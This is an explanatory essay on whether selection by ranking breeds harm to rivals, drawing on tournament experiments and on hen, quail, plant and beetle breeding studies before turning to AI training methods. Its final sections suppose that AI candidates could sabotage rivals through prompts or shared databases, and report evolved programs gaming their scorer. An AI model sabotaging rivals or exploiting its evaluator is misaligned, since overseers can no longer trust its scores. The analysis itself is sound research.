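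In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students do real work, addressing letters and stuffing envelopes for half an hour in groups of eight. Everyone earned a dollar per envelope, adjusted for quality, and in some groups the top producer also won $25. In one version of the contest, only a supervisor judged the work. In another, the students' counts and quality ratings of one another's envelopes also affected the result. A postal worker later checked all the work independently.

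| Pay scheme | Envelopes produced | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted output according to peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| $25 prize, supervisor judges | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| $25 prize, peers also judge | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

The prize raised output when peers had no say and lowered it below the piece-rate level when they did. Students systematically undercounted only the rivals who had produced more than they had, and only when the count mattered. They would typically credit a rival who was four envelopes ahead with a lead of three. We'd expect this targeting when only first place pays. Students were less selective in their quality ratings, marking down even rivals who had produced no more than they had.

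Most of the lost output came from discouragement. Only 60% of the students in the peer-judged contest expected their colleagues to count correctly. Once Carpenter and colleagues took these expectations into account, the drop in quality-adjusted output disappeared. Students who expected unfair counts apparently saw less point in working hard.

### Incentives and selection

These experiments show how people respond to rewards. A worker who sees from the contract that sabotage would be rewarded can start at once, and can stop when the contract changes. Selection can produce the same behaviour, but only if some candidates have a heritable tendency to harm, which then takes generations to spread. If the resulting saboteurs are inflexible, the population keeps its habits until selection removes them. An agent that can reason and has also been through selection may be subject to both processes.

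A person who wants as much money as possible won't pay $1 to cost a colleague $10 unless doing so wins a prize. In a small population, selection can favour paying the $1 even with no prize, because the number of copies a candidate leaves depends on how its score compares with the others'. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* finds that when entry is costly, players shaped by selection in a finite population enter contests more often and put in more effort than players who maximise their own payoffs. In *Evolutionary determinants of war*, Konrad and Morath (2013) used Schaffer's concept to study small groups such as neighbouring countries. They found that players with evolved preferences reject some peaceful divisions that payoff-maximising players would accept, and fight instead.

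Lazear's remedy of shrinking the prize gap doesn't carry over neatly to selection either. The closest equivalent is to give the best candidates fewer extra copies. A smaller prize gap reduces a worker's reward for sabotage but not its downsides, so the worker does less of it. For a candidate under selection, the reward and the downsides both depend on the score. If copies are proportional to score and the breeder halves the advantage of each extra point, the attacker's 1-point loss and the rivals' 10-point loss both matter half as much. Harm spreads more slowly, but the threshold stays at 11 candidates.

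## What did the poultry experiments find?

In 1982 William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, began breeding hens to share a cage without killing one another. Egg producers routinely trimmed hens' beaks to limit the damage from pecking. Muir hoped to make trimming unnecessary, so he left his birds' beaks intact. He selected whole families, although people often cite his results as proof that breeding from the best individuals produces bullies.

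### Selecting whole families

Muir put the daughters of each male together in a cage of nine, so cage mates were half or full sisters. He judged each cage as a whole on survival and egg production, and bred from the entire family or from none of it. A hen that laid well while her sisters died did little for her family's chances. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, gives these yearly figures:

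| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mortality | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per day from 100 living hens | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Total weight of eggs per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Eggs per hen housed is a cage's total egg count divided by the number of hens that started the year, so early deaths lower it. Most of the increase came from hens living longer, and the rest came from a higher laying rate. At the old rate, hens that survived 348 days would have laid about 181 eggs each.

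Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation, which surprised Muir. Offspring normally keep only part of their parents' advantage over the average, but in their 2013 quail paper, Muir and colleagues recalled that offspring in the first generations of this experiment gained more than their parents' whole advantage. They attributed this to social effects, which can make the heritable differences available to selection larger than the visible differences between birds.

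Part of the rapid drop in mortality may have come from differences between years rather than from selection. Muir kept an unselected control line, but he housed those hens one to a cage, where no other hen could peck them. In generation 6 their mortality was 9.1%, about the same as that of the selected hens in shared cages. That is an impressive result for the selected hens, but it doesn't show how many unselected hens would have died in shared cages that year.

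Conditions in a hen house vary from year to year, and deaths from cannibalism are very sensitive to crowding, light and climate, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*. Hens in single cages would show the effects of a change in feed or an outbreak of disease, but not of a change that made hens peck each other more. If generation 2 had a bad year, mortality would have fallen afterwards without any selection, and the offspring would have seemed to improve by more than their parents' advantage. The fall in mortality from 68% to 8.8% therefore doesn't show how much was due to selection and how much to better conditions.

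### Three lines in the same cages

Better evidence came in generation 7, when Muir and J. V. Craig compared the selected hens with the unselected control line and a commercial strain. They housed hens of each stock individually and in cages of 12, with beaks intact and only one stock in each cage. The hens entered the cages at 17 weeks of age. By 58 weeks, 20% of the selected hens in the 12-hen cages had died, compared with 54% of the control hens and 89% of the commercial hens, according to a 2014 review by Muir and colleagues.

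The gap of 34 percentage points in mortality between the selected and control hens is the best measure of the effect of Muir's selection, because the two lines had the same origin and lived in the same cages at the same time. This effect is large, though smaller than the 59-point fall in mortality over the generations. The selected line's mortality was also higher in this comparison, which used larger cages and covered a different period, than in generation 6, so none of these percentages is a fixed property of a line.

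There was only one line of each kind, and small breeding populations drift apart by chance. Breeders later used group selection to produce another pair of lines, one selected for high productivity and survival and the other for low. *Dopaminergic system and aggression in laying hens* classes the low line as highly aggressive and the high line as much less so. This offers some reassurance, because chance alone would be less likely to move two lines in the expected directions.

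The selected hens also had better plumage than the other two stocks, with no significant difference in body weight. In another paper, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, Hester, Muir and colleagues (1996) exposed all three stocks to cold and then to heat. In shared cages, fewer of the selected hens died in the heat.

In single cages, the commercial hens laid the most eggs, followed by the selected hens and then the control hens. In the 12-hen cages, the selected hens laid the most. *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard* (Durham, 2009) describes the gentler birds as matching commercial output, which understates their output in shared cages and overstates it in single ones.

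In these tests, Muir left the hens' beaks untrimmed and kept the lights at full strength so that their pecking would show. Commercial producers trim beaks and dim the lights, so the difference between the lines of hens would probably have been smaller on an ordinary farm.

### Were the surviving hens less aggressive?

A line can have fewer deaths because its hens attack less or because they are better at avoiding attacks. Craig and Muir (1996) watched the birds to find out which, in a companion paper also titled *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*. In the 12-hen cages, the selected hens fought and threatened each other the least and the commercial hens the most, with the control hens in between.

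Craig and Muir replaced birds that died, so the stocks with the most deaths also received the most newcomers. Hens often fight when a stranger arrives, so the replacements may have added to the fighting in the commercial cages, which complicates the ranking of the stocks.

Craig and Muir also set up contests between pairs of birds. Selected and control hens did not differ, but selected males were more aggressive than control males and dominated them. Muir had judged families by how hens fared in cages of hens, so his selection had no direct way to reduce fighting among males. Family selection made hens safer to live with in cages like the ones he used, but it didn't make birds gentler in every setting.

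Pecking may not be aggression. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Kinder, Gentler Hens For the '90s* (1994), Ian Duncan, an animal behaviour researcher at the University of Guelph, blamed it largely on misdirected feeding, suggesting that caged hens come to mistake their cage mates for food. A breeder who selects on survival in shared cages doesn't need to know why hens peck. Bijma, Muir and Ellen (2014) pointed out in *Response to commentary on "Examples of overlooking common sense solutions"* that estimating direct and social effects requires no assumption about the cause.

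### The superchicken story

Most people who have heard of these hens know a different version, which the evolutionary biologist David Sloan Wilson tells when introducing an interview with Muir in ProSocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016). In Wilson's account, Muir ran two parallel experiments. In one, he bred each generation from the most productive hen in each cage of nine. After several generations the hens were so violent that six in a cage of nine were dead and the three survivors had plucked each other bare. In the other, he bred from all the hens in the best cages, and egg production rose by 160%.

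Purdue Alumnus' *Down with the Pecking Order* gives a slightly different account, in which one cage held star layers collected from several cages and another held average hens. The management writer Margaret Heffernan made the story famous in a 2015 talk, comparing the star layers to companies that give their best performers all the resources and power. More than two million people have watched the talk.

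The part of the story about whole cages is accurate, including the 160% rise from 91 eggs to 237. But Muir's 1996 summary of his programme mentions no line bred from the best hen in each cage, and none of the three stocks he and Craig compared was such a line.

The 2014 review by Muir and colleagues explains where the violent hens came from. Muir drew both his starting stock and his control line from one sample of a commercial Dekalb strain. The company went on breeding its own birds, selecting throughout for the productivity of hens housed alone. Twenty years after the first sample, the researchers took a second, and these later birds were the "individually selected" hens.

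In the same interview that carries Wilson's version, Muir explains that breeding companies moved their test birds into individual cages because nobody can tell which hen laid an egg when several share a cage. Picking the best layer out of nine would have required something like trap nests, which hold each hen until someone has recorded her egg.

Muir and colleagues wrote in 2013 that the hen work had directly compared individual and group selection, starting from the same base population, but this is only loosely true. The lines shared ancestors, but Muir ran one breeding programme for seven generations, while a company ran the other for about two decades with its own goals and stock of birds. The dates also don't quite fit, because the comparison appeared in 1996, and a 20-year gap would put the first sample several years before Muir began selecting in 1982. The commercial hens are therefore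 a useful example of what one company's breeding produced, but they are not one arm of a controlled experiment.

The death toll in the story is also doubtful. The 2014 review includes photographs of both kinds of hen after 12 months in cages of 12. If the famous picture of three survivors is one of these, nine hens had died rather than six. Either way, the measured mortality of 89% was higher than the story's six in nine (67%).

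### Harm that never paid

The housing matters because a hen that lives alone gains nothing by attacking others. In Wilson's version, hens that attacked their cage mates outperformed them and passed on the habit. That couldn't have happened with the company's hens, which were selected in single cages. Yet by 58 weeks, the company's hens kept in shared cages had died at a much higher rate than the control hens.

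One possible reason is a negative covariance between direct and social effects, meaning that genes for laying well also tend to make a hen more dangerous to others. Selecting for egg production would then make hens more dangerous even if no selected hen benefited from harming others.

The hens may also have become worse at coping with attacks. Hens that can't avoid being pecked tend to die in shared cages, which keeps that weakness rare, but they survive and breed in single cages. The extra fighting that Craig and Muir saw among the commercial hens suggests that the attackers had changed, but the victims may have changed too.

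Selection can therefore make candidates harmful even when they don't affect one another while being selected. A breeder can select them in isolation, using a score that doesn't measure their effect on others, and discover the damage only after putting them together. That damage depends on a genetic link between the score and harmful behavior, which may not exist, whereas in shared cages a hen can also gain directly from her rivals' losses.

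Other studies suggest that this link is not universal. Earlier studies had already produced conflicting results on whether breeding for eggs makes hens more aggressive. *Estimation of genetic parameters* (2004) ranked breeding males twice, once using egg records from hens in single cages and once using records from hens in group cages. The rankings were almost identical, which implies that selecting on single-cage records would also improve laying in groups. This is nearly the opposite of the reversal Muir saw. Both results could be right if the hens in the 2004 study did each other little damage.

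In an Egyptian experiment with 2,880 hens, breeders selected for egg number over four generations, using about the top 15% of females and 10% of males. *Genetic response and metabolic adaptation to partial-record selection for egg production* reports average mortality below 5% per generation, with no significant difference from an unselected line. This shows that breeding for egg number doesn't necessarily cause many deaths within four generations. But four generations is far less than two decades of commercial breeding, and the low mortality is evidence against harmful pecking only to the extent that the hens had a chance to peck each other.

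Crossbreeding may also undo gentleness. When breeders crossed Muir's gentle line with a commercial one, the offspring were closer to the commercial parent in both mortality and aggression. The evidence is weak, because the 2014 review by Muir and colleagues cites only a personal communication for this result, but the question matters in practice because most commercial hens are crosses.

### Cleaner tests in quail

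Muir's later experiments with Japanese quail avoid most of these problems, because his laboratory ran all the lines itself. He selected two lines for weight at 43 days, one using only each bird's estimated direct effect and the other using its total breeding value.

After six generations, birds in the line selected on direct effects weighed slightly less than at the start, though the change was not statistically significant, and their mortality had risen. Birds in the line selected on total breeding value weighed more than at the start, and their mortality had fallen slightly. Lecture slides from the University of New England give mortality at the end of the experiment as 23.8% in the first line and 3.4% in the second. The slides list 25 generations rather than six, but these are probably Muir's overlapping hatch cycles, about five of which make one full generation.

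This is the clearest poultry evidence that individual selection can increase harm. The breeder wanted heavier birds, but their weight did not increase and more of them died. However, the experiment had only one line of each kind.

The second quail experiment, which Muir and colleagues published in 2013, varied only the housing. The researchers used the same statistical model in both lines to estimate each bird's breeding value from its own weight and its relatives' weights, then bred from the birds with the highest estimates. Birds in the kin line lived with half siblings, while those in the random line lived with unrelated birds.

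| | Kin cages | Random cages |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gain per cycle | 1.30 g | 0.13 g |
| Standard error | 0.31 g | 0.40 g |
| Gain over 17 cycles at that rate | 22 g | 2 g |
| Mortality, cycles 10 to 18 | 6.6% | 8.5% |

*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes the random line's response as negative in one place and reports a gain of 0.13 grams in another. The standard error is three times that gain, so there is no good evidence that individual selection among strangers changed the line's weight in either direction.

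Having a control in the same conditions proved valuable in the sixth cycle, when a bad batch of vitamins went into the feed and the birds' weights dropped sharply. Anyone following a single line might have blamed the breeding. Because both lines ate the same feed, the researchers could subtract one line's weights from the other's, and the difference still grew steadily. Muir's early hen generations had no comparable line in shared cages.

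The quail mortality figures cover only the later cycles, so they don't show whether deaths fell in the kin cages, rose in the random ones, or both. The researchers found the difference highly significant, but their test treats each bird as an independent case. One violent quail can kill several cage mates, so the deaths were not independent, and the test probably overstates the certainty.

Lower mortality also explains little of the weight difference, even though dead birds counted as weighing zero. For birds of about 100 grams, a difference of 1.9 percentage points in mortality would change the average by about 2 grams, but the lines differed by about 20 grams, so most of the benefit of kin cages came from better growth among the living birds.

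The line selected on total breeding value, whose birds also lived among strangers, gained 0.52 grams per cycle with a standard error of 0.25. Muir and colleagues describe this as significantly better than the random line. The published figures don't clearly show this, because the 0.39-gram difference between the two lines has a standard error of about 0.47 if the estimates are independent. The kin line did better than both, although its breeder never estimated a social effect.

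### Survival in commercial hens

The geneticist Esther Ellen and her colleagues tried a similar approach within a commercial breeding company. The candidate hens lived alone, as the company preferred, but some of their relatives lived in family groups with intact beaks, each with four or five siblings. The breeders selected hens by how long these relatives survived. This let them keep the convenience of single cages and still take account of how a family behaved in a group.

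The programme ran for six generations. In three of them, the researchers bred a line for long survival, a line for short survival and a control line. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* gives the differences in days survived:

| Generation | Long-survival line minus control | Control minus short-survival line | Long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
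| 5 | −12 | 40 | 28 |
| 6 | 19 | 7 | 26 |

The long-survival line outlived the short-survival line every time, so selecting on relatives' survival appears to work. The size of the improvement over unselected controls is much less certain. In generation 1 the long-survival hens lived 13 days longer than the controls, although theory predicted a gain of only 1.7 days, and in generation 5 they died 12 days sooner. Selection was also weak because the researchers had to choose most parents before they knew much about how long the relatives would live. In later tests, the long-survival line behaved less fearfully and had fewer wounds on the comb and toes.

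The same review uses estimates of direct and social effects to predict how other selection methods would affect survival. The figures below are the predicted days of survival gained per generation if the chosen parents or groups score one standard deviation above average.

| | Strangers | Half siblings | Full siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purebred, individual selection | +9.7 | +12.6 | +15.5 |
| Purebred, group selection | +9.6 | +16.1 | +22.1 |
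| Crossbred, individual selection | −8.1 | 0.0 | +8.1 |
| Crossbred, group selection | +10.5 | +17.5 | +24.1 |

When unrelated crossbred hens share a cage, breeding from the longest-lived individuals is predicted to shorten the average life by 8.1 days per generation. For unrelated purebred hens, the same method is predicted to lengthen it by 9.7 days, about as much as group selection would. The predictions differ because crossbred hens with good genes for their own survival tend to shorten their cage mates' lives. In crossbreds, the estimated correlation between a hen's genetic effects on her own survival and on her cage mates' survival ranges from −0.83 to −0.37.

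The estimates in purebreds range from −0.31 to +0.18, and none differs significantly from zero. The predicted gain of 9.7 days assumes a positive value and would be smaller if the value were negative. Commercial companies select within pure lines but sell crosses, so better survival in the pure lines doesn't necessarily mean that hens on farms live longer.

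## What did the plant and beetle experiments find?

A plant can harm its neighbours by growing tall enough to shade them, or by growing more roots and taking up water and nitrogen they could have used. Some of this growth would help the plant even if it had no neighbours, but extra height does little for a plant alone in full sun. It helps mainly by letting the plant overtop its neighbours, and it uses resources that could have gone into seed.

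A crowded plot often produces the same amount of seed however densely the plants started out, which Donohue (2004) describes as the "law of constant yield". If a square metre produces 10,000 seeds whether it holds 100 plants or 1,000, one plant can produce more seeds only if others produce fewer. When every plot contributes equally to the next generation, plants compete only with others in their plot, which favours the spread of traits that harm neighbours.

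### Leaf area in a cress

*Multilevel selection* (Goodnight, 2005) describes Goodnight's 1985 experiment, which directly compared individual and group selection in the small cress *Arabidopsis thaliana*. Each population consisted of sixteen plants growing together on sterile agar, and each treatment had nine populations. For group selection, Goodnight kept the three populations with the highest average leaf area, the three with the lowest, or three at random. For individual selection, he kept the eight plants in each population with the most leaf area, the eight with the least, or eight at random. Combining the three options at each level gave nine treatments. Each surviving population then founded three new ones, and each surviving plant contributed two offspring to each of those, which restored the original numbers.

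Leaf area responded to group selection but not to individual selection. Weak selection on individuals probably doesn't explain the difference. If plants in the same population are no more alike than plants chosen at random, the averages of 16 plants vary a quarter as much as single plants do. The best eight plants would then have differed from their neighbours in leaf area by roughly three times as much as the best three populations differed from the rest.

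The result does suggest that the plants had heritable social effects, but it doesn't require the negative correlation with direct effects that *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* infers. Goodnight compared each plant only with the other 15 in its own population. Each plant receives the social effects of everyone in the population except itself, so its rank depends on its direct effect *minus* its own social effect. Under this kind of selection, the change in the average is proportional to

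V(D) + (n − 2) × Cov(D, S) − (n − 1) × V(S).

With 16 plants and no covariance, the average falls once the social variance exceeds a fifteenth of the direct variance. So leaf area could have stayed the same without any genetic link between growing well and suppressing neighbours.

The choice of comparison group can decide the outcome in animals too. On Muir and colleagues' estimates for quail caged with strangers, breeding from the heaviest birds in the whole flock raises average weight slightly (the covariance is +6.6). Breeding from the heaviest birds in each cage would lower it (24.6 − 16.8 − 15.6 = −7.8). Housing relatives together can reverse a decline when selection is across the flock, but not when it is within cages. A breeder who compares siblings within a cage selects on the differences between them, so relatedness only slows the change.

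A later experiment measured natural selection in stands of the same cress. Larger and more elongated plants did better as individuals, but groups did better when their members were smaller and less elongated. This supports the idea that traits that help a plant outcompete its neighbors harm the stand, at least when the plants are crowded.

### Trees

Foresters usually want thick trunks, and a tree can thicken its trunk by taking light and water from its neighbours. The same review gives estimates for two traits in the eucalyptus *Eucalyptus globulus*. The first column of figures does not account for social effects, and the second does.

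| Trait | Ordinary heritability | Total heritable share | Correlation of direct and social effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trunk diameter | 0.34–0.42 | 0.05–0.08 | about −0.9 |
| Leaf disease | 0.41 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

A forester who ignored trees' effects on their neighbours would think trunk diameter highly heritable and expect much faster progress than they would get. When direct and social effects have a correlation of −0.9, the variance of the total breeding value can be as low as 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of the direct variance. The eucalyptus figures are 12% to 24%, close to this minimum. Each extra centimetre that a eucalyptus owes to its own genes comes with a combined loss of about 0.8 centimetres among its neighbours. A forester who picked the thickest trees from a stand of unrelated ones would therefore keep only about a fifth of the apparent gain.

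In Sitka spruce, the correlation for diameter is −0.93, which is among the most negative values in the review's table, apart from those for contests that must have a loser.

Leaf disease shows the opposite pattern in the same species of eucalyptus. Trees with genes for less disease also tend to have neighbours with less disease, so the total heritable share is larger than the ordinary estimate. A breeder who knows that a species competes strongly for one thing therefore can't assume its top performers harm their neighbours in other respects.

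### Crops

In *The Breeding of Crop Ideotypes* (1968), the agronomist C. M. Donald argued that a good wheat plant should be a weak competitor. In a farmer's field, the neighbours are all the same variety, so strongly competitive plants take light from each other. Donald's ideal wheat had a single short, strong stem, a few small upright leaves and a large ear. Such a plant would do badly among taller, leafier wheats, so a breeder who grew varied plants side by side and kept the ones with the most grain might well throw it out.

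Peter Jennings and colleagues reported a similar result in rice the same year. They grew mixtures of tall, leafy varieties and short ones. The short varieties yielded more when grown alone, but in the mixtures the tall ones shaded them and largely displaced them over successive crops. This happened without anyone choosing the tall plants, because they sowed each crop with seed from the last one, and the plants that got the most light supplied most of the seed.

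Weaker competitors do not always yield more. In *Evolutionary Agroecology*, Jacob Weiner and colleagues (2017) grew 35 varieties of spring wheat both in mixtures and in pure plots. The varieties with intermediate success in the mixtures did best in the pure plots, yielding on average 35% more than the varieties that were most successful in the mixtures. The least successful varieties also yielded poorly in pure plots, since some plants lose to competitors because they are weak.

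This suggests that selecting on yield per plant may work for a while and then go too far. Early on, it removes varieties that grow badly whatever is planted beside them. Later, when most of the remaining plants are vigorous, they are more likely to differ in how much they take from each other. A breeder who measured only single plants would see the selected plants do better against their neighbours in both stages.

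Breeders can avoid the problem by comparing pure plots, though this takes more land and seed than comparing single plants. Geneticists have tried another approach in *Arabidopsis*, looking for gene variants that promote cooperation. They reasoned that such a variant should raise the output of a stand in which every plant carries it, but put a plant at a disadvantage when its neighbours are competitive. They found one region of the genome with a large effect, where the rarer variant was associated with higher output in dense stands. If crops have similar variants, breeders could select for them with a DNA test instead of measuring how each plant affects its neighbours.

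### Wade's flour beetles

Red flour beetles, *Tribolium castaneum*, live and breed in flour, so a single vial can hold a whole population. The biologist Michael Wade used them to test group selection and published papers on the work in 1976 and 1977.

Each treatment had 48 vials, each started with 16 adults. After 37 days, Wade counted the adults. In one treatment, he took the founders for the next round from the vials with the most adults, and in another, from the vials with the fewest. In the controls, each vial supplied the founders for one new vial, regardless of how many beetles it held.

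Both kinds of group selection worked within three or four rounds, and at times the selected populations differed from the controls by more than 200%. The average control population fell from over 200 adults to near 50 in nine rounds, although the experimenters did not favour small populations among the controls.

Wade attributed this fall in the controls to individual selection inside the vials, meaning natural selection among beetles sharing a vial. A beetle that eats its neighbours' eggs, for instance, gets a meal and leaves its own offspring fewer competitors, but the vial ends up with fewer adults. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* misleadingly describes this as individual selection for *increased* population size that produced a decrease. A single beetle has no population size, and Wade did not select individual beetles for any trait.

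Inbreeding may have caused part of the fall in the controls. Starting each vial with 16 beetles for nine rounds produces about as much inbreeding as one mating between brother and sister, and inbreeding often reduces fertility. It can't explain why the populations selected for large size did so much better, because they also started each round with 16 beetles. But it does make the fall in the controls weaker evidence that selection among individuals breeds harm than its size suggests.

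In another flour beetle experiment, researchers selected individual red flour beetles for fast development. With continued selection, the beetles became much better at competing with a related species. Further tests indicated that this may have been because the larvae had become more cannibalistic. If so, selecting for a trait that sounds harmless also made the beetles more harmful to others.

Relatedness also affects cannibalism. Indian meal moths evolved to be less cannibalistic when their larvae could not move far and so were more likely to meet siblings.

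### How the small populations stayed small

In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that Wade's beetles show how naive some biologists had been to suppose that predators would limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. According to the essay, when Wade selected for small populations, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to breed less.

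Cannibalism could plausibly keep a beetle population small. Red flour beetles routinely eat eggs. *Effects of flour conditioning on cannibalism of T. castaneum eggs and pupae* reports that larvae ate 12 eggs over four days, adult females ate seven and adult males ate two. Luyten, MacPherson and Stevens note that cannibalism dramatically affects population size in a related species. Their inbred high- and low-cannibalism strains of that species remained different for more than two decades without further selection, which is good evidence that the tendency is heritable.

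But in his 1976 paper, Wade tested the beetles for nine traits that could affect population size, including fertility, development time and several kinds of cannibalism. On average, adults in the low populations were less cannibalistic toward eggs and larvae than adults in the controls. This seems puzzling at first, because the low populations did as well as the controls or better, on average, on every trait tested, yet they held far fewer adults.

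The averages hid significant differences among the low populations in five of the nine traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, others developed more slowly, and others laid fewer eggs. Wade's explanation was that "there are many ways to achieve low population size". A population needed only one of them to have a low count, so averaging across populations that were small for different reasons hid each one's weakness.

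The popular version is partly right. Some of the low populations ate more of their young. Others had lower fertility, which resembles restrained breeding, though nothing suggests that the beetles were holding back for the good of the group. The 1976 paper doesn't support the detail about female larvae.

Slow development may have lowered the adult count without making the population much smaller. A red flour beetle takes about a month to grow from egg to adult, and Wade counted adults after 37 days. If development took a week longer, many beetles would still have been larvae or pupae on that day. Selection acted on the adult count, which a delay could reduce as effectively as eating eggs.

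Selection for large populations didn't remove every kind of harm either. The high populations did better than the controls on all the traits that Wade expected to increase population size, except for larvae eating eggs. Larvae eat the most eggs, so a substantial source of loss remained. The populations could apparently grow enough by other means.

Muir's hens became safer under group selection because cages in which hens killed one another scored low. In Wade's low treatment, vials in which beetles ate one another's young scored better. Group selection reduces harm only when harm lowers the group's score, and only to the extent that groups can raise their score by reducing harm.

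### Why group selection worked so well

Goodnight's 2005 review lists 12 sets of laboratory experiments on group selection, eight of them with flour beetles. All 12 found a significant response, usually larger than classical models would predict. This perfect record may partly reflect publication bias, since failed experiments are harder to publish. Marín, Clark and colleagues, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, found 280 studies that they count as empirical support for multilevel selection, 180 of them in the laboratory. They acknowledge publication bias, and by "support" they mean only that researchers explicitly measured selection at different levels, so the total doesn't show how often group selection beats individual selection.

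The responses to group selection were strong partly because many experimenters formed each new group from a single old one, which lets differences between groups build up over generations. Early models instead mixed the survivors together before forming new groups. Another reason is that group selection can act on combinations of individuals that work well together, which selection on individuals tends to miss.

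Goodnight tested this second explanation with communities of two flour beetle species. He selected whole communities for a higher or lower value of one trait, either the population size of one species or the rate at which its members left. The experiment had eight treatments with two replicates each, and the communities responded to selection. When he measured each species alone, the differences between the high and low lines disappeared.

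Finally, he paired each selected population with an unselected strain of the other species. The differences in leaving rate came back, so they required only the presence of the other species. This did not restore the differences in population size, which depended on the particular two populations that had been selected together.

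## Which AI training methods let candidates affect one another?

AI candidates may never meet, unlike hens in a cage or beetles in a vial. Two networks can train on separate machines for weeks, connected only by a list that ranks their scores. Whether selection can reward harm under a given training method therefore depends on whether candidates meet, whether they are scored relative to one another, and whether the members of a group are copies of one another.

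### Candidates scored alone

When Jaderberg and colleagues introduced population-based training in 2017, each model earned its score in its own copy of the task. They trained between 10 and 80 game-playing agents at a time. One rule replaced agents in the bottom fifth with copies of agents from the top fifth. Another rule compared each agent with one other drawn at random, and replaced the first with a copy of the second if the second had a higher average score over its last ten games and a statistical test suggested the gap wasn't luck.

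Like the translation models from the same work, these agents had no way to change a rival's score. In Griffing's model, this means that every social effect is zero and a candidate's total breeding value equals its direct effect. The covariance that determines whether the average rises or falls then equals V(D), the variance of the direct effects, which can't be negative. An agent can overtake a rival only by raising its own score, so ranking can't reward sabotage.

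Jaderberg and colleagues also trained 45 pairs of competing networks. In each pair, a generator produced images and a discriminator tried to tell them from real photographs, so each network succeeded at the other's expense. But the program scored each pair on the quality of its images and copied both networks together, so neither could be copied without its partner. A discriminator that overpowered its generator would have lowered the pair's ranking.

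Several agents can share a world without any candidates meeting. If one network controls every player in its own copy of a game, and the developer scores the network on what all the players achieve, a player that harms another lowers its own network's score. The players are clones, and the developer compares their network with networks in other worlds. This arrangement did best in the theory.

Evolution strategies, another family of methods, keep a single set of weights, θ. In each round the program makes N copies, adds different random noise to each, and scores them. It then moves the original weights towards the noise that went with high scores:

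θ ← θ + (α / Nσ) × the sum of Fᵢεᵢ.

Here εᵢ is the noise in copy i, Fᵢ is that copy's score, σ is the size of the noise and α sets how far the weights move. Many versions replace the scores with ranks. The copies are nearly identical, but their relatedness is about 0, as it is for other agents with one recent parent. None of this matters for harm when each copy runs by itself, as it usually does.

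In most genetic programming, the program tests each candidate separately, and tournament selection compares the scores of a few of them, so the candidates don't interact. Some developers decide the tournaments by matches between candidates instead. The candidates then do interact, though the method is still called tournament selection.

### Programs written by language models

A newer kind of search uses a language model to write the candidates. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe Google DeepMind's version. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any program automatically. The system then repeats these steps:

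1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts them in a prompt, usually with their scores, and asks a language model to improve the parent.
3. It applies the model's edits to make a new program.
4. It runs the evaluator on the new program and stores promising ones in the database.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares this loop to natural selection. The candidates are programs, and each is scored alone. If the task is to find a large graph with some property, the evaluator runs the program, checks the graph and returns its size as the score, whatever the other programs found. The system ranks the programs afterwards, when it decides which to keep. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs go back into the database.

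The programs do influence each other through the prompts. In principle, a program could contain a misleading comment that caused the language model to write worse versions of the program's rivals. This would be a social effect, and it would be heritable if the program's descendants kept the comment. But this is hypothetical, and the comment would have to make new versions of the rivals worse without doing the same to the program's own descendants.

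Many of these systems divide the population into islands, which *EvoMaestro* (2026) describes as sub-populations that evolve independently. Islands preserve variety but make competition local. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, used five islands with at most five programs each. The search drew 70% of parents from the top fifth by score, and after every 50 new programs it copied each island's best program to neighbouring islands. Giving up one point to make a rival lose ten stops being worthwhile once a group reaches 11 members, well above the five on each island. If these programs could damage one another, a program could therefore benefit from sabotage even if it lowered its own score.

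Whether candidates can affect one another depends partly on what writes them. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) notes that AlphaEvolve and similar systems, in their default settings, produce each candidate with a single request to a language model that has no tools for running code. AgenticEvolve instead uses a persistent agent that runs its own experiments between formal evaluations. Ishibashi and colleagues' system, Vesper, runs up to four coding agents at once. Each can read, change and test files freely in its own copy of the code, which keeps the agents from overwriting each other's work. The agents also share a database of past attempts, which they search for ideas. An agent that could alter the database's records as well as read them could lower a rival's score.

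Even then, selection might not breed saboteurs, because it acts on the programs and not on the agents that write them. If an agent deletes a rival's file, its own program may win as a result, but that program doesn't contain instructions to delete files, and an unchanged language model writes the next candidate. The behavior could spread only if later agents inherited a record of it, such as a note in the database recommending it. But if a program itself deletes files while the evaluator runs it, its descendants inherit that code.

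Programs in these searches do sometimes exploit the scoring function. With one of the models Ishibashi and colleagues tested, a checking agent flagged about 8% of candidates for doing so. When the researchers turned the checker off, some candidates recorded scores above ten billion on a geometry problem whose best known answer is about 2.6. This shows that the search keeps whatever raises the score, including code its designers never wanted, though exploiting the scoring function isn't sabotage of other candidates.

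### Opponents and neighbours

In two-sided games, candidates have to play against one another. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, in which two teams try to carry off each other's flags. Players can send opponents back to their base by "tagging" them. Each training match put two agents against two others, all from the same population and preferably of similar skill.

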